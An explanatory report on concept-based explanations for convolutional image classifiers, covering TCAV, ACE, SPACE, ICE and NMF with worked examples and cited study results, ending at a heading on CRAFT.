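# Explaining image classifiers with concepts found by clustering: relevance scores, grounding elements and the effect of noise

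## What a concept explanation consists of

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's output in terms of visual patterns that a person can recognise, such as stripes, wheels or lettering. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make trained models understandable, and it arose largely from dissatisfaction with heatmaps, an older kind of explanation. Most of the work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a long-established type of image classifier, and most of it is post hoc, meaning that it explains a network that has already been trained, without changing it.

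Suppose a network labels a street photo "police van". A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, colours each pixel by its importance for that output. One common measure of importance is the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as the pixel's value changes. If the heatmap highlights the van's side door, the network may have responded to the letters painted there, a badge, a band of blue paint or a large flat panel, and any of these could produce much the same heatmap.

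*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heatmap for a photo of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape determined the classification. The paper's heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body for almost every bird, whatever the species. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) report that a well-known CNN labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heatmap did not explain why, but a concept analysis pointed to "dirt", which is common in photos of shovels, and to "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

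Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used their method ACE to find something a heatmap cannot show: the police lettering and the tyres matter a lot when a classifier identifies police vans, and the asphalt under the van does not.

### The classifier in two halves

To get such an answer, a method has to open the network somewhere in the middle. A CNN is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. Cutting the stack after one layer gives two functions:

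f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the image, h is the part of the network up to the cut, and g is the part after it. The numbers h(x) are the image's activation at that layer, and g turns them into one score per class. These scores are usually logits, the raw values before conversion to probabilities. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation. Other papers use different letters, and *CRAFT* swaps g and h.

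A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. Each filter computes one number at every position, producing a grid called a feature map. Each map is one channel of the layer, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 channels. One map might have high values wherever the picture contains a dark round rim and values near zero elsewhere. Many channels have no such clear meaning, and much of the research assumes that the network represents a concept with a combination of channels.

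There are two usual ways to turn this stack of grids into a single vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, lay all the values end to end, which gives 100,352 numbers for 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid. The alternative is to average each feature map over all its positions, which leaves 512 numbers. Averaging discards location, so a wheel in the left corner of a picture and one in the right corner end up with similar vectors, which suits most later methods.

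The layer at which the network is cut affects which concepts a method can find. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of successive layers. Colours were easy to recognise throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose in the higher layers. A researcher looking for blue paint can therefore cut at an early layer, but a later one is better for finding a police badge.

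### Representation, grounding elements, relevance score

*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) says that a method must provide, for each concept it extracts, a representation inside the network, examples that show the visual cue, and a score for the concept's importance to the prediction. Other papers use different terms and order the steps differently, but these parts recur.

The representation is the concept's place in activation space, where each activation is a point. It can be a cluster of points, a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions; Achtibat and colleagues use single channels. Kůr and colleagues distinguish the concept from its representation. They define a concept as a function that assigns every image a number between 0 and 1, such as the degree to which "wheel" is present, and the vector is only the network's internal counterpart of that function.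 The distinction is useful because an algorithm will return a cluster even when no person could say what its members have in common.

A reader can learn a good deal about a concept from a dozen cropped pictures of tyres, but nothing from a vector of 512 numbers. Papers call such pictures concept examples, segments, patches or prototypes; this report calls them all "grounding elements". In some methods, the user chooses the pictures first and derives the vector from them. In others, an algorithm finds the representation, and the pictures that fit it best illustrate it. In both cases, a person supplies the word "tyre". Ghorbani and colleagues call the names they give their concepts a subjective interpretation, and a reader who sees the same pictures may prefer "dark circle".

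The relevance score states how much the concept counts towards a class. Papers also call it importance, attribution or contribution. A concept can be present in most images of a class without being relevant to the classification. Asphalt, for example, appears in almost every photo of a police van, so its patches form a coherent cluster, but it hardly affects the class score. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats extraction and importance estimation as two steps, so concepts from one method can be scored with another. A coherent set of pictures can still have a misleading relevance score, so a user who approves of the pictures has not yet checked the score.

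Scores can be local, explaining one image, or global, explaining a class or the entire model. Lettering may be the leading concept for "police van" globally, but in a photo where a parked car hides the lettering, the network must have relied on something else. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, point out that a global score averages over many inputs and need not match what the model relied on in any one of them, which is a problem for anyone investigating a particular mistake. Local explanations alone make it hard to draw conclusions about a class. Someone with only heatmaps who wants to know whether ears matter for "cat" must look through the cat images one at a time and form an impression. Visual-TCAV computes a local score for each image and then averages these into a global score, for instance over 200 pictures of zebras.

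### Grouping activations with k-means

If no one has specified the concepts in advance, an algorithm has to find groups among the activations. The simplest choice is k-means, which sorts vectors into k groups, where the user chooses k. It starts with k centres, often k of the vectors drawn at random. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. It repeats these two steps until no vector changes group.

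For example, suppose a layer has two channels, one responding to dark rims and the other to letter-like strokes. Three wheel patches have activations (8, 1), (7, 0) and (9, 2), and two lettering patches have (1, 8) and (2, 9). With k = 2, both starting centres happen to fall on wheel patches, at (8, 1) and (9, 2). In the first pass, the lettering patches go to different clusters, because (1, 8) is slightly closer to the first centre and (2, 9) to the second. The centres move to about (5.3, 3) and (5.5, 5.5). In the second pass, all three wheel patches are closest to the first centre and both lettering patches to the second. The centres move to (8, 1) and (1.5, 8.5), and a third pass changes nothing.

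K-means reduces the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their centres. Neither step can increase this sum, so the procedure always stops. It sometimes stops at a worse grouping than a different start would have given, so users often run it several times. K-means also assigns every vector to exactly one group, which causes two problems later. A patch that shows both a tyre and the road must count as one or the other, and a patch that resembles nothing else in the collection must still go into a group.

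### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A cluster shows which patches belong together, but measuring how the concept affects the class score also requires a direction to move along in activation space. Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction that points from images without the concept towards images with it. To find a CAV for stripes, for example, the user collects some pictures of striped things (30 from a search engine were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' tests) and a set of random pictures, and passes both through h.

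Kim and colleagues then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It learns weights w and an offset b, and assigns an activation a to the concept when w · a + b is positive. The boundary where this sum equals zero is a flat surface, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing to the concept side. The CAV is w scaled to length one. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original software defaults to a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides.

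The other way needs no training. Average the activations of the concept pictures, average those of the random pictures, and subtract:

v = mean(concept activations) − mean(random activations)

The centre of a k-means cluster is the mean of its members, so this CAV is the cluster's centre minus the mean of the random images.

The two recipes can give noticeably different directions. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to the classifier being optimised for separation. In their two-dimensional toy example, the concept lies along the horizontal axis and unrelated variation lies along a slanted line. The classifier's direction tilts to avoid the slanted variation because this reduces the overlap between the two sets, while the difference of means stays close to the horizontal. They also tested three image collections with deliberately planted concepts,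 such as a timestamp on photos of skin lesions, so that they could compare the same picture with and without the concept. The difference of means was closer to the true direction at every layer, although the classifier's weights separated the examples better. An explanation needs the true direction, so this result favours the simpler recipe, the difference of means, at least where the network encodes the concept along a straight line.

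With a CAV in hand, Testing with CAVs (TCAV) asks of each image in a class whether a small step along the CAV would raise the class score. Let s(a) be the score that g gives the class for activation a, and let v be the CAV. The directional derivative for image x is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [s(h(x) + εv) − s(h(x))] / ε = ∇s(h(x)) · v

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive:

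TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 zebra photos out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept doesn't consistently raise or lower the class score. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogleNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the test removed it.

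The formula uses only the sign of S(x), so a photo in which the step would barely raise the class score counts as much as one in which it would raise the score a lot. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" might receive identical TCAV scores even if the dimples contribute far more. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account, though their own score did follow the known answer in an experiment with noisy captions. Each image counts as either 0 or 1, which *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies as a possible cause of large variance in the score, because a slightly different CAV can change an image's value when the derivative is close to zero.

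The derivative in TCAV measures the effect of adding a little more of the concept to an image. People tend to read it as a measure of how much the concept already in the image contributed to the answer, for example how much the stripes in a photo contributed to "zebra". These two quantities can differ widely when the network's response has levelled off.

### Where noise enters

All of these quantities come from data, and errors can get in at three places.

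Example noise consists of wrong, stray or randomly drawn images among those that define a concept. A search for "striped" may return a few plain shirts. Ghorbani and colleagues discuss a case in which an automatic method may pick up a patch of grass that appears in only one police-van photo. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, attribute many noisy concepts to methods that crop images at random or along outlines unrelated to the network's responses. Means and fitted boundaries both depend on their examples, so stray images can shift the concept for every image later explained with it.

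Image noise is corruption of the image being explained, such as sensor noise, blur or dead pixels. It makes the activation compared with a concept inaccurate, even though the concept itself may be sound. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers built so that every prediction passes through a layer of concept scores.

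The explanation method can also introduce artefacts. A standard CNN classifier takes a rectangular image of fixed size, but a segment that follows the outline of a wheel is neither rectangular nor the right size. The method must fill the area around the segment with some colour and stretch the result, and the network then responds to the filling and the distortion as well as the wheel. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, add that many of the usual filling colours are not neutral for the network. Cleaner photographs would not remove these artefacts, because the method adds them to each patch it processes.

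## Clustering image segments: ACE

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has thought to test and collected pictures of, and the list of possible concepts is endless. Ghorbani and colleagues add that people may guess badly which concepts matter. An analyst studying how a network recognises basketball photos would probably test the ball but might never think of the players' shirts. The researchers' method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), chooses the concepts automatically. It cuts photos of one class into pieces, groups the pieces by their activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group.

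Ghorbani and colleagues require concepts to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if each example of it makes sense on its own and different people understand it in a similar way. A patch of stripes meets this requirement, unlike a single pixel. A concept is coherent if its examples look like one another and unlike the examples of other concepts. It is important if the network needs it to classify images of the class correctly. A TCAV score concerns adding a concept rather than removing it, so it cannot establish importance, which Ghorbani and colleagues checked with separate experiments.

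### From photographs to clusters

They applied ACE to Inception-V3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They picked 100 of the classes at random and drew 50 training images from each.

ACE first cuts the images into segments with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), a form of k-means. As *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains, SLIC treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for its colour and two for its position. The cluster centres start evenly spaced across the image, and SLIC then assigns pixels and moves centres as in standard k-means. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour end up in the same segment, so segment borders tend to follow the outlines of objects.

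Ghorbani and colleagues ran SLIC three times on every image to get 15, 50 and 80 segments, for a total of 145 overlapping segments per image and 7,250 per class. The 15-segment run is meant to capture whole objects, and the finer runs parts and textures. A neural network trained to segment images by meaning would produce cleaner segments but need more computation, and most such networks can't work at several resolutions. Some SLIC segments are meaningless, and others contain several things.

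ACE then pads each segment with grey, resizes it to the network's input size without preserving its proportions, and passes it through the classifier. Ghorbani and colleagues record the activation at a late layer, "mixed_8". They compared several layers and chose this one as the best compromise between matching textures and matching objects.

ACE measures how similar two segments look by the distance between their activations. Earlier research had found that distances between activations near the end of a large CNN are a good guide to what people see as similar.

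K-means sorts the segments into 25 clusters. Because it must place every segment somewhere, ACE afterwards keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the rest as outliers. It also discards clusters that are not typical of the class. A cluster survives in any of these cases:

- its segments come from more than half of the 50 images;
- they come from more than a quarter of the images, and there are more than 50 of them;
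- there are more than 100 of them.

The sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 members. The rules remove stray content, such as the grass beside one police van, even if SLIC cuts it into many similar pieces.

Finally, ACE computes a CAV for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's segments as the concept images, and then computes a TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues note that another relevance score could replace TCAV.

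### A worked example with wheels and sky

Suppose the chosen layer has two channels, and SLIC has cut six segments out of photos of police vans. Three show wheels and have activations (4, 1), (5, 1) and (6, 1). Three show sky and have activations (1, 4), (1, 5) and (1, 6). K-means with k = 2 puts the wheels in one cluster, centred at (5, 1), and the sky in another, centred at (1, 5). The grouping is stable because every segment is closer to its own centre than to the other one. For example, the wheel segment at (4, 1) is 1 unit from the wheel centre and 5 units from the sky centre.

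Let the activations of the random images average (1, 1). The difference of means gives the two directions:

wheel: (5, 1) − (1, 1) = (4, 0), which has length one after scaling to (1, 0)

sky: (1, 5) − (1, 1) = (0, 4), which has length one after scaling to (0, 1)

The next step uses whole photos of vans rather than segments. The table gives each photo's gradient and the gradient's dot product with each of the two directions.

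| Van photo | Gradient of the van score | Derivative towards wheel | Derivative towards sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| TCAV score | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A little more "wheel" would raise the van score in three of the four photos, while a little more "sky" would lower it in three. The sky score of 0.25 therefore does not mean that sky contributes a third as much as wheels. Only the signs of the derivatives count, so the wheel score would still be 0.75 if the first photo's derivative were 0.05 instead of 0.5.

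### Replacing the trained classifier

The example uses the difference of means, whereas ACE trains a linear classifier for each CAV, as Kim and colleagues did. The training has to be repeated for every cluster and for many sets of random images, which takes a long time in layers with hundreds of thousands of values. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replaced it with an average. Their CAV points from the mean of all the images, concept and random together, to the mean of the concept images. With equally many of each, and writing μ for a mean,

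μ(concept) − [μ(concept) + μ(random)] / 2 = [μ(concept) − μ(random)] / 2

so the direction is the same as in the example. Computing it was on average 46.4 times as fast as training a support vector machine.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also worked out when the two methods agree. If both sets of activations follow normal distributions with the same spread in every direction, the difference of means gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way of separating two groups. A support vector machine gives the direction that Fisher's method would find from the support vectors alone, which are the examples that determine where the machine's boundary lies. In layers with many dimensions, most examples are support vectors. In late layers of seven networks, they made up 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to almost 100% of the random ones.

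Schmalwasser and colleagues expect these assumptions to fail in practice, so they also measured the agreement. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged between 0.8 and 0.9 for the networks they compared. In one layer of a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, however, the trained boundary separated concept images from random ones with 95% accuracy, while FastCAV reached 55%, little better than guessing. Accuracy differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of these cases.

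Schmalwasser and colleagues then ran ACE on Inception-V3, once with FastCAV and once with the trained classifier. The highest-scoring concepts showed similar patches, including stripes for the lionfish, and the numbers of relevant concepts were close: 24 with FastCAV and 22 with the classifier for police vans, 22 and 24 for lionfish, and 19 and 18 for zebras. They regard the explanations as equivalent, which is fair for the choice of concepts but less so for the scores. They list the top four scores for each of the three classes, and FastCAV's is higher in all twelve comparisons. The top police-van concept, for example, scored 0.88 with FastCAV and 0.78 with the classifier. A user who kept only concepts scoring above 0.8 would keep three for police vans with FastCAV and none with the classifier.

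Nobody knows the true importance of these concepts, so the comparison can't show which scores are more accurate. FastCAV is more stable, though. When Schmalwasser and colleagues changed the random images, the directions for Inception-V3 had an average similarity of 0.80 with FastCAV and 0.34 with the trained classifier. This stability and the result of Pahde and colleagues on planted concepts are good reason to prefer the simpler method.

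### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency by asking 30 people to pick out the one image in six that didn't belong to the same concept as the other five. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand in an existing dataset. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE and 97% for the hand-labelled concepts. The difference is only 0.3 of a question out of 15, which suggests that ACE's concepts were about as coherent as the hand-labelled ones. An earlier step in ACE helped its score by discarding all but the 40 most central segments of each cluster.

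To test meaningfulness, participants answered another 15 questions, each comparing four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class. They picked the real concept as more meaningful in 95.6% of cases, then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words accounted for 77% of descriptions. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

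Ghorbani and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts have a consistent meaning, though it is weaker evidence than the intruder test. People could see that the segments belonged together, but more than two in five chose a different word from the majority, and "person" and "face" suggest different things about what the network responds to. Neither test involved the relevance scores.

### Adding, removing and stitching concepts

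To check the scores, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes, segmented them and assigned each segment to the concept it most resembled. They then removed concepts from the images, starting with the highest TCAV score. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. In the reverse test, adding only the top five concepts brought accuracy to about 80% of its original level. For comparison, they also tried the concepts in random order and from lowest score to highest. This is good evidence that the ranking is informative, although images with parts removed are unlike any in the training set, which is a problem for all deletion tests.

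The network also needed surprisingly little of an object's structure to classify it. Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 pictures per class by pasting segments of the class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. Inception-V3 classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly for 20 classes, and more than 40% for over half the classes. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Scattered pieces of zebra skin were enough for the network to classify a picture as a zebra, even with no legs or head in the right place. This fits other research finding that CNNs rely heavily on texture and local detail. It also lends some support to the segment-based approach, since a method that cuts images into pieces would miss a lot if the network depended mainly on how the pieces fit together.

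Some of the top concepts were unexpected. The most important one for basketball was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the network had learned a real regularity in its data. That regularity would mislead it when an image showed a ball on an empty court. For carousels, the lights mattered more than the seats.

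Finding such shortcuts is probably the most practical use of ACE. Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, applied it to an Inception-V3 network they had trained to recognise 38 kinds of healthy and diseased leaves. The network's test accuracy was 95%. For black rot, segments with disease spots scored higher than unaffected parts of the leaf. But background colours also scored highly. The photos of apple scab had a uniform light purple background, and those of spider mites on tomato leaves had a darker, grey-brown one. Shadows beside the leaves, which resemble the dark patches some diseases cause, were also among the important concepts.

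In the classes where the network did worst, the top concepts were mostly background. Amara and colleagues conclude that the network had failed to learn the symptoms of those diseases. They did not photograph the same leaves against other backgrounds, so the conclusion depends on the TCAV scores being right.

### When size matters: SPACE

ACE enlarges each segment to fill the network's input, which can make TCAV scores wrong. A wheel is recognisable at any size, but a hole in a metal part may be a normal feature at one size and a defect at another. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in industrial quality control, where the camera usually stays in one place and the size of a mark in the image carries information.

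Their method cuts each image into equal squares, ranks them using a heatmap and keeps the top 10%. It fills the network's input by repeating a square in rows and columns, so a pinhole appears many times at its original size. The squares also don't follow outlines, whereas SLIC tends to cut along a crack or an edge, which removes the surroundings that make it recognisable.

SPACE groups activations with OPTICS, an algorithm that finds regions where they lie close together. Unlike k-means, OPTICS does not need the user to choose the number of clusters, and it does not assume that clusters are round.

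Posada-Moreno and colleagues found another fault in ACE. It compares padded and stretched segments with complete random photographs, so the CAV may partly represent the padding and stretching instead of the concept. SPACE cuts and tiles its random images in the same way as the concept images, which removes most of this difference.

One comparison of ACE and SPACE used photos of concrete, half of them cracked. Cracks are the only feature that distinguishes the two classes, and the network recognised them with 99.9% accuracy, so a correct explanation should almost certainly contain them. In each of two example runs, SPACE found one concept, squares with cracks, and gave it a TCAV score of 1.0. ACE also produced clusters that showed cracks, but most of them scored close to 0, and no concept in its three runs scored above 0.61. A TCAV score near 0 would mean that adding "crack" lowers the network's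 score for "cracked" in almost every image, so a person who recognised cracks in these grounding elements would have read that they counted against the class. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) also write in *FACE* that ACE often introduces artefacts and may not match how the model decides.

In a larger comparison, Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained three types of network ten times each on three datasets: the concrete, metal nuts with coloured marks, and leather with coloured marks. They looked at the extracted concepts and counted those that showed the labelled defect. The table gives the average share of such concepts for ACE at its three usual resolutions, and the range of averages for SPACE across the square sizes they tried.

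| Dataset | Network | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked concrete | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.94–1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.86–0.89 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Marked metal nuts | DenseNet-121 | 0.36 | 0.43–1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.70–1.00 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.57–1.00 |
| Marked leather | DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 0.53–1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.45 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.38–0.58 |

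SPACE has the higher share in every row, but the measure favours a method that returns few concepts. For the metal nuts, SPACE usually found one or two concepts, while ACE found about ten, two to four of which showed the coloured marks. ACE therefore found more relevant clusters in total, but most of its clusters were irrelevant.

The measure also assumes that the network uses the defect that people labelled, and the last of their cases shows why this is risky. A manufacturer's images showed 139 sound cast metal parts and 141 defective ones, mostly with pinholes. The network classified every test image correctly. SPACE found that pinholes were important, but so were a yellow line along one edge and the letters on the back of the part. An expert told Posada-Moreno and colleagues that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with slightly different lines and letters. The network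 could no longer have relied on these differences once the factory changed moulds. ACE's runs produced large pieces with the yellow line but no concept specific to pinholes, which would have suggested that the network ignored the actual defect.

SPACE still needs squares of a suitable size. If the squares are smaller than the feature that matters, the results get worse, as the lower ends of several ranges in the table suggest. Tiling also creates artificial lines where the copies meet, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues advise against using it on images that naturally contain similar lines.

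### What the grouping leaves out

Clustering causes other losses. ACE deliberately discards rare concepts, because a feature found in only one or two photos is weak evidence about the class, but this can also remove rare shortcuts. If a photographer's logo appears in three of the 50 images and the network relies on it whenever it is there, the frequency rules will probably remove the logo before ACE scores it.

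The user also has to choose the layer, the three resolutions, the number of clusters and the number of segments to keep. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built around ACE, defaults to 10 clusters instead of 25 and to the layer "mixed4c", and lets the user change both. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept for a reliable CAV, while ACE keeps at most 40. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested choosing the resolutions separately for each class, since a street contains more distinct things than a landscape, but left this to future work.

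These choices affect what the user sees. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high scores. With fewer clusters, they might have been merged into a single "ocean" concept. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats the three surfaces differently or whether the clustering had split one concept. Some clusters made no sense to people, but none of these was among the five most important concepts of any class.

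The most basic restriction comes from k-means, which assigns each segment to a single cluster even if the segment shows both a wheel and some road. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a concept in ACE is therefore either present or absent. The explanation also leaves out the discarded segments and the distance between each remaining segment and its cluster centre, and ACE cannot measure how much this lost information matters to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the loss for k-means by replacing the activation at each position in the image with the nearest cluster centre and computing the class scores with the rest of the network. The results were further from the original predictions than with either of two methods that describe an activation as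 a mixture of concepts.

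## Replacing clusters with mixtures: ICE and CRAFT

Two later methods, ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation) and CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization), use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to represent an activation as a mixture of concepts. A patch where a tyre meets the road can therefore count partly as tyre and partly as road.

In this example, a layer has three channels, which respond to dark rims, fine grain and flat grey surfaces. The concept "wheel" is the direction (2, 1, 0) and "road" is (0, 1, 2). The table gives the activations at four positions in a photo and how much of each concept each activation contains.

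| Position | Activation | Wheel coefficient | Road coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 2 |

Position 2 is one part wheel and one part road: (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). The best k-means grouping with two clusters puts position 2 with the road and replaces its activation with that cluster's centre, about (0.7, 1.7, 2.7), which keeps only a third of the response to dark rims. Positions 3 and 4 show another weakness of clustering. They point in the same direction and differ only in strength, so NMF treats them as a weaker and a stronger instance of one concept. K-means compares distances, so it may split a single direction into two clusters, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

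In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, and the algorithm has to find them together with the coefficients. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UV, with no negative numbers in U or V

Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of U holds one activation's coefficients. NMF minimises ‖A − UV‖², the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their reconstructions. Finding the best U and V together is computationally intractable in general, but finding either one with the other fixed is a manageable least-squares problem, so the software alternates between the two. As with k-means, the solution can depend on the starting point.

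Allowing only non-negative numbers suits CNNs, because most of them already set negative activations to zero. It also makes the result easier to interpret, because a patch is described as a sum of concepts, such as some wheel plus some road, with nothing subtracted.

### One problem with different restrictions

K-means fits the same formula. If each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each activation's reconstruction is one row of V, its cluster centre. *A Holistic Approach* uses this to show that the main extraction methods all minimise ‖A − UV‖² and differ only in their constraints on U and V. In this view, V is a dictionary, and each method approximates every activation from its entries.

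| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| K-means | each activation uses exactly one dictionary entry, with coefficient 1 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the entries are perpendicular to one another; coefficients may be negative |
| NMF | neither entries nor coefficients may be negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | a neural network computes the coefficients, and only a few may differ from zero |

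PCA finds the directions along which the activations vary most. No other method reconstructs the activations better with the same number of directions, but the directions are often hard to interpret. A dog's head that appears in every photo of a dog class adds little variation, so PCA may give it no direction of its own. PCA can also produce reconstructions with negative values, which the layer never outputs.

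Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three CNNs, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, matched them as closely as possible and measured how much the matched directions differed. The table gives the results for ResNet50. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two networks.

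| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Difference between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

NMF is only slightly less accurate than PCA, and its concepts change much less when the images change. Fel and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise, which is reasonable, though k-means is the most stable of the three. Even PCA leaves a residual about half the size of the activations, so an explanation built on any of these dictionaries covers only part of what the layer contains.

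They also repeated the comparison at several depths of ResNet50, and the later layers gave better results. Researchers usually apply ICE and CRAFT near the end of the network, a choice they had made mostly out of habit.

### ICE: a coefficient times a weight

Zhang and colleagues designed ICE to fix flaws in ACE. ICE passes whole photos of one class through the network instead of cutting them up, so it needs no padding or stretching. It then takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. At each position of the grid, the values of all the channels form one vector, so a 7-by-7 grid gives 49 vectors per photo. ICE stacks the vectors from all the photos into the matrix A and factorizes it.

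The coefficients of one concept across the grid form a coarse heatmap of where that concept appears. Their average measures how much of the concept the photo contains. ICE uses the photos with the highest averages as grounding elements and highlights the regions where the coefficient is above half of its range.

In many CNNs, only two steps follow the last convolutional layer. The network averages each feature map over its positions, then multiplies the averages by a set of class weights w and adds a constant, the bias. A concept with direction v therefore has a fixed weight for the class, v · w, and its contribution to a photo's class score is

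contribution = (mean coefficient over all positions) × (v · w)

We can treat the four positions in the example as a complete 2-by-2 grid. Let the class be "police van", with weights w = (2, 1, −0.25) and bias 0.25.

| Concept | Mean coefficient | Weight for the class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (2 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.75 | 2·2 + 1·1 + 0·(−0.25) = 5 | 3.75 |
| Road | (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1 | 0·2 + 1·1 + 2·(−0.25) = 0.5 | 0.5 |

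The photo contains more road than wheel, but the wheels contribute more than seven times as much to the score. With the bias, the total is 3.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 4.5. The network's own averages for the three channels, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, give the same score: 3 + 1.75 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 4.5. Kůr and colleagues show that the two scores match exactly because the reconstruction is perfect and the remaining steps are linear.

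The contribution improves on the TCAV score because it has a size as well as a sign and refers to the concept present in this photo. At an earlier layer, however, the weight is not fixed, so ICE has to average the gradient over many images.

ICE's factorization doesn't force grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom to be different concepts, though *CRAFT* objects that ICE ties concepts to location in this way. All positions share the same dictionary, so two similar patches of grass get similar coefficients for the same direction, wherever they are.

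### Whether people can read the mixtures

Zhang and colleagues tested the concepts on 157 people recruited online. Each participant saw a photo with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each participant saw concepts from only one method and one network.

| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
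| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The k-means in this test grouped positions in the feature maps instead of image segments, so it was not quite ACE. The evidence for preferring mixtures to clusters therefore comes more from their closer match to the network's output than from what people can see.

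In the first setting, participants who saw PCA concepts were right only half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, yet the two groups reported similar average confidence (78.3% for PCA and 77.7% for NMF). People's confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether they have understood a concept.

### CRAFT: crops and sub-concepts

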